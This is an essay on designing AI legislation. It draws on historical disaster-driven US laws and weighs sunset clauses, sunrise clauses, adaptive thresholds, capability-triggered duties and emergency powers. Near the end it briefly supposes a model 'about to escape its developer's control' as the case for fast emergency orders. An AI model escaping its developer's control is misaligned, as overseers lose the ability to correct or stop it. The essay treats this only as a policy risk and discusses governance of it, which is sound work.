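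Critics of AI rules who fear laws written in a panic have a problem if they also want legislators to wait for demonstrated harm. The clearest demonstration is a disaster, so waiting for one makes it more likely that legislators will write the law while voters are frightened. Legislators could avoid this by preparing a law in calm conditions and passing it only if evidence arrives. They could also learn from accidents that are serious enough to investigate but too small to cause panic.

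Four episodes in American history help to test the claim that laws made after a disaster are bad and permanent.

| Rules | How long action took | Did they work? | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, 1838 | About two decades of fatal explosions, then ten weeks after a major one | Poorly, until stricter laws in 1852 and 1871 | Congress strengthened them twice |
| Food and medicines, 1906 | Decades of failed bills, then four months after a shocking novel appeared as a book | Partly: labels became more honest, but medicines didn't have to be safe | Congress strengthened the drug law in 1912 and 1938, and officials modernised meat inspection in 1996 |
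| New medicines, 1962 | Three months after news of thalidomide spread in America | Yes, but fewer new medicines appeared | Congress later eased the path for some medicines and paid for faster reviews |
| Nuclear plants, after 1979 | About 14 months to a full plan | Serious faults became rarer, but costs rose | Regulators limited new requirements and withdrew some old ones |

#### Steamboats

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed an inspection law that July. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe". Local judges had to find inspectors who understood steam engines and had no financial interest in building them. Few people met both conditions, and standards varied from place to place.

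In 1852 Congress acted even faster, 33 days after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, but the second law was much better. It specified pressure tests and boiler materials, and required pilots and engineers to have licences. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain why the 1838 law failed. By 1852, Congress had 14 years of experience with a weak rule.

Enforcement remained local, however. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded while running on a badly repaired boiler and carrying far too many passengers, killing an estimated 1,700 people. Six years later Congress created a national inspection service, whose duties eventually passed to the Coast Guard. The early mistakes lasted a long time, but they left gaps in protection rather than imposing excessive restrictions.

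#### Food and medicines

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, appeared as a book in February 1906. By the end of June, Congress had passed one law on meat inspection and another on food and drugs. Reformers had been promoting food and drug bills for more than twenty years, so Congress already had a text to work from.

The drug law banned false labels but didn't require medicines to be safe or effective. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it didn't forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law the following year but didn't require proof of safety until 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

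The meat law is better evidence for lock-in, because it suggests that an outdated method can survive for decades when the industry is comfortable with it. The largest meatpackers came to support the law because it restored customers' confidence, and taxpayers paid for inspection. For most of the twentieth century, inspectors judged carcasses mainly by sight, touch and smell, which can't detect dangerous bacteria. The government didn't adopt a modern system until 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers killed four children.

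#### Thalidomide

The 1962 drug amendments show that an incident can lead to a useful rule that would not have prevented it. The main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which would not have stopped thalidomide because it was an effective sedative. The existing safety law had already kept thalidomide off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and the scandal gave him the votes to pass a bill that had stalled.

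Other parts of the law addressed the danger more directly. Thalidomide's American distributor had given it to about 20,000 people through doctors who were supposedly testing it, and many patients didn't know it was experimental. The amendments required researchers to get patients' consent. They also ended a rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically if officials didn't object in time.

The effectiveness rule addressed a real problem. When officials reviewed 3,443 products that had reached the market before 1962, they judged 1,051 of them ineffective. That benefit has to be weighed against the fall in new medicines that Peltzman measured. Congress has never repealed the rule, but in 1983 it added incentives to develop medicines for rare diseases, and its 1992 law on fees made reviews faster.

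#### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, confused by their instruments, reduced the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on public health, so the accident, like the AI incidents of 2026, was mainly a warning.

The government investigated before it wrote most of the new rules. After about six months, a presidential commission blamed poor training and control-room design as well as equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its full plan in May 1980. The industry also set up its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons, so compulsory and voluntary measures changed at the same time. Significant safety events fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in the late 1990s, although more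 experienced operators may explain part of the improvement.

The new requirements also made plants more expensive and delayed those still under construction. They weren't the only cause of the industry's decline, because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Regulators later corrected some of the excess. Since the 1980s they have generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant improves safety enough to justify its cost. From 2000 they let plants remove special sampling equipment that had been required after the accident.

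#### What the cases have in common

Higgs was right that governments rarely return to where they were, since none of these fields went back to having no rules. But Congress or regulators later changed the rules in each field, and the worst early failures came from laws that were too weak. These cases are a small sample, and all concern visible products with physical defects. Wider government powers over people, such as the surveillance that followed the dynamite attacks, may be harder to limit because secrecy hides mistakes in their use.

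The quality of these laws depended less on how quickly Congress acted than on what people had learned beforehand. Three Mile Island also shows the value of learning from smaller accidents. In 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also reduced the cooling water. They recovered in time because the reactor was running at low power. Engineers who studied the event warned that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

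## Rules designed to be revised or to expire

When writing a law, legislators who expect to learn from accidents can give it an end date, make its start depend on a condition, or let officials change its details. Each device sets a default for what happens if nobody acts.

What happens by default when a regulator misses a deadline can determine whether a rule has any effect. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology examined a blueprint that would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test every frontier model before release. The center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless the center had enough staff to test every new model on time. American drug law had a similar default for new medicines until 1962.

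### Choosing a default

The worked example on waiting, in which a rule costs 20 a period and prevents harm of 100 if the technology is dangerous, can show when a rule should expire by default. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the legislature will be deadlocked when the truth comes out after the first period. A permanent rule stays in place during a deadlock, even if the technology has proved safe. A temporary rule lapses, even if the technology has proved dangerous. If *p* is the chance of danger, the expected costs over both periods are

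permanent rule: 30 + 10*p*
temporary rule: 20 + 60*p*

The temporary rule is better if *p* is below 0.20. The chance of deadlock doesn't affect that threshold, because it changes the expected loss from both mistakes in the same proportion.

A temporary rule can be worth passing even when a permanent one isn't. If the chance of danger, *p*, is 0.15, the expected loss is 29 under the temporary rule and 31.5 under the permanent one. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 30 if the legislature could never act later. If *p* is 0.25, the permanent rule is better than the temporary one, with an expected loss of 32.5 compared with 35. Expiry therefore suits rules against unlikely or modest harms better than rules against severe ones.

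### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier say that this shifts the burden of proof to the law's supporters, who have to show that it works. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, adds that a clear end date can make legislators more willing to accept bold measures in an emergency. He admits that a vague clause leaves companies unsure whether the law will survive and how far to adapt to it.

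Supporters of a successful safety rule may struggle to prove that it is still needed. If audits prevent accidents, for example, they will have few accidents to point to when the renewal vote comes.

#### State agencies

In 1976 Colorado became the first state with a general sunset law. The law set end dates for regulatory agencies, such as trade licensing boards, and required a review of each before legislators decided whether to keep it. About 35 other states adopted the idea within a few years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews were time-consuming and ended few agencies, mostly minor ones.

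Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977 and employs permanent staff to review agencies. Most agencies survive, but legislators often use the renewal bill to change how an agency works. That is a better result than automatic renewal, and it depends on staff whose job is to find out what the agency has achieved.

Texas has also come close to losing agencies that almost nobody wanted to abolish. In 2017 legislators ended their regular session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had used the renewal bill as leverage for unrelated measures, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board. Two years later, legislators couldn't agree on the future of the plumbing board. The governor kept it open with emergency powers he held because of a hurricane.

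#### Surveillance powers

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It gave the other two a new end date and renewed them again in 2010 and 2011. One of the two was Section 215, which let investigators demand business records.

These renewals did little to expose how the government was using Section 215. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, reformers knew about the program and could use the deadline to press for change, and Congress ended the bulk collection. In 2020 the power lapsed because the House, the Senate and President Trump failed to agree on another renewal.

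Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 legislators seriously debated requiring warrants for searching those communications for information about Americans, but the proposal failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212, which left the existing rule in place.

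#### Rules that restrict an industry

In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons beyond its ten-year limit. But the extension was part of a larger bill, which then failed, and the ban expired that September. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism. One senator blocked quick passage, and the programme lapsed.

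Expiry can therefore lead to real review, routine renewal or an accidental lapse. Deadlock helps whoever wants the rule to lapse, which for a restriction on industry usually means the companies that have to comply. Officials who want to keep a surveillance power can warn that a lapse would endanger the country, so they often get at least a short extension. These are only a few cases, but frontier safety duties resemble the chemical programme more than they resemble surveillance powers, because they impose costs on a few organised companies and protect a scattered public from something that may never happen.

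Congress might well be deadlocked over AI too. Senators' talks on a bipartisan safety bill stalled in late September 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Sunrise clauses

A sunrise clause delays a law until stated conditions are met, for example until an agency has hired enough technical staff or a reliable test exists. The delay leaves open how companies will comply, so they don't have to spend money on methods that officials may later reject. Frazier cites California's privacy agency as an example of what can go wrong without such a clause. The agency missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed enforcement. He thinks the legislature should have tied the duties to the agency's hiring.

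If a law starts only once staff are in place, opponents can keep it from ever starting by refusing to pay for them. Legislators can prevent this by also setting a latest start date. The European Commission first proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties begin once it had confirmed that the necessary standards were ready, or by a fixed date at the latest. The final amendment kept only fixed dates.

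The same device can prolong a restriction. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI would end only when a new department was ready. Refusing to fund staff would therefore hurt developers under this bill, although it favours them under an ordinary sunrise clause.

### Mandatory review

Legislators can also require someone to study a law's effects on a fixed schedule while the law stays in force. This avoids accidental lapses, but nobody has to act on the findings. According to Frazier, nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few.

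He pairs this with a later study of 22 agencies, in which 90% of reviews led officials to revise, clarify or remove some text. The Labor Department, for example, expected to save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years by matching its chemical labels to the international standard. Frazier infers that legislators probably make many mistakes in statutes too. The 90% figure is weak evidence for this, because agencies may have chosen to review rules they already planned to change, and clarifying a sentence doesn't mean the rule was wrong.

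In a newspaper essay, Frazier proposes independent studies that would automatically trigger amendments if a law missed its objectives. An automatic trigger can suspend a duty or change a number, but someone still has to write a better rule. It could also amend a law for the wrong reason, since incident reports may rise only because companies are reporting more honestly.

### Thresholds that an agency may update

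A legislature can decide which kinds of developers it wants to cover and let an agency set the exact threshold. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use SB 1047, which was vetoed, to show why this helps. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Officials could have updated its computing threshold, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new bill. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

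Winter and Bullock acknowledge that start-ups probably wanted the fixed cost threshold as a guarantee that the law would never apply to them. An agency that can raise a threshold can usually lower it too. It may also leave an outdated number in place, since updating it takes work and draws complaints. The adaptive speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose face the same problem, because a regulator would have to revise them every period.

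In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests a threshold that would change as the technology advances. In 2023 she and two colleagues proposed that developers register any model larger than the largest then available, OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested the model and what risks they knew of. The threshold is based on the limit of officials' knowledge, so it doesn't assume that larger models are always more dangerous. But it would miss a small model with a new and dangerous ability.

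The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to write three sets of rules within 180 days, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The official would have only narrow power to make rules, which limits overreach but may leave some mistakes for Congress to fix.

### Duties triggered by a measured capability

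A law can impose a duty once a model can do something dangerous, instead of relying on the model's size or cost. Leading developers have already made voluntary "if-then" commitments. If a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for example, the company promises to stop customers from getting that help. Skladany objects in *Adaptive AI Laws* that such promises don't cover every company and carry no penalties. He wants legislators to write such duties into law now, even though few would apply at first. Legislators could then choose their response before a crisis, and companies would know what to expect.

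A developer that tests its own model has a reason to do so half-heartedly, because it would face heavy duties if the model proved to have the ability. If nobody tests the model, those duties never begin. A legislature could reverse this default by applying the duties to every very large model until an independent tester finds that it lacks the ability. That would be safer, but companies would remain under the duties during any delay in testing.

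Skladany would also use social effects as triggers. For instance, people would get extra unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs. Unemployment can rise for many reasons, so the law would have to specify how officials identify AI's share. Such a trigger also works only after people have lost their jobs. Waiting for harm to occur may be acceptable for benefits, which can arrive a little late, but not for rules meant to prevent mass deaths.

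### Temporary emergency powers

An emergency power lets officials act before they have complete evidence, and a short time limit on each order reduces the harm from a mistake. The time limit does not provide this protection if officials can easily renew their own orders. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

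The FRONTIER Act would require a fresh finding of danger after 90 days, which would make renewal harder, especially if a court examined the finding. Anthropic's draft bill would involve a judge from the start. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Until the judge ruled, the developer could presumably go ahead. This would protect companies from a mistaken order but could be dangerous if a model were about to escape its developer's control.

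### Radical Optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, both of LawAI, published *Radical Optionality* in April 2026. In it they argue that governments should avoid heavy AI regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The argument has four premises:

1. AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and may do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
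3. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the necessary expertise, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first premise in the essay. Someone who rejects it might still want better-informed officials, but would have little reason to spend as much on them as Winter and Bullock recommend.

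Winter and Bullock's first priority is information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive facts confidentially to the federal government. Winter and Bullock cite a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which they say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Independent auditors would later check the companies' safety plans and whether the companies followed them. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law.

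Congress would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and more money, and agencies could pay experts more or call on a reserve of them in an emergency. Security standards would help companies protect their model weights, because a government can't restrict a model that a foreign state has already stolen. Winter and Bullock favour setting duties through flexible definitions and rules that apply only once a stated condition occurs.

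The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify it. This reasoning could support almost any spending, so it doesn't help a government choose between two projects that need the same scarce experts. Winter and Bullock avoid using it to justify rules that slow innovation by arguing that AI's possible benefits are as vast as its risks, and that AI might even prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

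#### Does it postpone rules that people need now?

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set mandatory safety rules because they believed the summer's incidents had already shown a catastrophic danger, which, if true, would mean the time for preparation has passed.

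Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway and keep campaigning for more. The campaign groups want independent evaluations, so the two proposals overlap. But a modest law can reduce pressure for a stronger one, as Vermont's supporters of food labelling found when Congress passed a weak national standard.

The strategy also has no clear point at which preparation ends. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 of the bills Congress passed in 2023 became law, and use this to warn that a broad ban on state AI rules would be hard to reverse. The same figure is a reason to doubt that Congress would act in time once its experts found a danger. Winter and Bullock could answer much of this objection by asking Congress to pass a law now whose duties begin when an independent test finds that an AI system has a specified ability.

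#### Will officials use the powers too readily?

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) supports transparency and greater government expertise but warns that government capacity "can be used for bad ends". A government that could closely monitor and control how people use AI might violate their rights. Hadfield's register would give officials control as well as information, because businesses could buy only registered models and officials could stop a model's sale by suspending its registration. This power would help in an emergency, but an official could also use it against a company the president disliked.

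Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite a dispute in which they think the Defense Department misused its powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. For the powers they recommend, they rely on oversight by Congress and the White House. White House oversight is little protection if the president approves of the abuse, so court review and short time limits would be safer.

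Keeping officials weak doesn't guarantee restraint either. LawAI thinks the June export controls on Anthropic's models were so heavy-handed because the government was unprepared for the danger. Officials used powers that Congress did not design for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

### If the legislature does nothing

| Text | What happens by default | Which mistake could persist |
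|---|---|---|
| The EU's postponed high-risk duties | They begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties that are too heavy, and exemptions for older systems |
| The three-year preemption draft of June 2026 | The freeze on state laws and the federal audit duties both end | A return to conflicting state laws, and no federal audits |
| The SAFE AI Act's emergency authority, still an outline | Officials don't get the authority | Reliance on export controls and voluntary promises |

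#### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's duties will begin even if the technical standards are late again, unless Parliament and the member states' governments agree on another law to stop them. This default favours people who want protection, but industry persuaded legislators to change the dates once and could do so again. The exemption for systems already on the market is more likely to last, because companies benefit from it and the people those systems assess may not know it exists. The EU could correct this by giving older systems their own deadline, as it has for those that public authorities use.

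#### The three-year draft

Time-limited preemption lets Congress try a national rule without permanently taking power from the states. The draft's main weakness is that the federal transparency and audit duties would end when the freeze does. State laws suspended by the freeze would normally become enforceable again, but states without such laws would need time to write them. A developer might face no compulsory audit in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the federal duties for a year after the freeze ends.

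Ending both together gives each side a reason to negotiate, because companies would want to renew the freeze and safety campaigners would want to renew the audits. But in a rushed deal, Congress might renew only one of them.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency authority as "targeted" and the proposed law as built to adapt, but its announcement gives no time limit for emergency orders. If the authority passed, later deadlock in Congress would normally keep it in force unless the final text included an end date. A permanent authority could still be fairly safe if each order expired quickly. Officials could then respond to a sudden danger without waiting for Congress, and a mistaken order would end unless they justified it again.

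Whether an order should expire by default also depends on what the developer plans to do. If an order expires too soon, officials can issue another one while the model runs only on the company's own servers, but a new order can't recall copies of the weights once the developer has published them. Congress could therefore let orders against ordinary use expire automatically, but require a court's approval before a developer under such an order could publish the model's weights.
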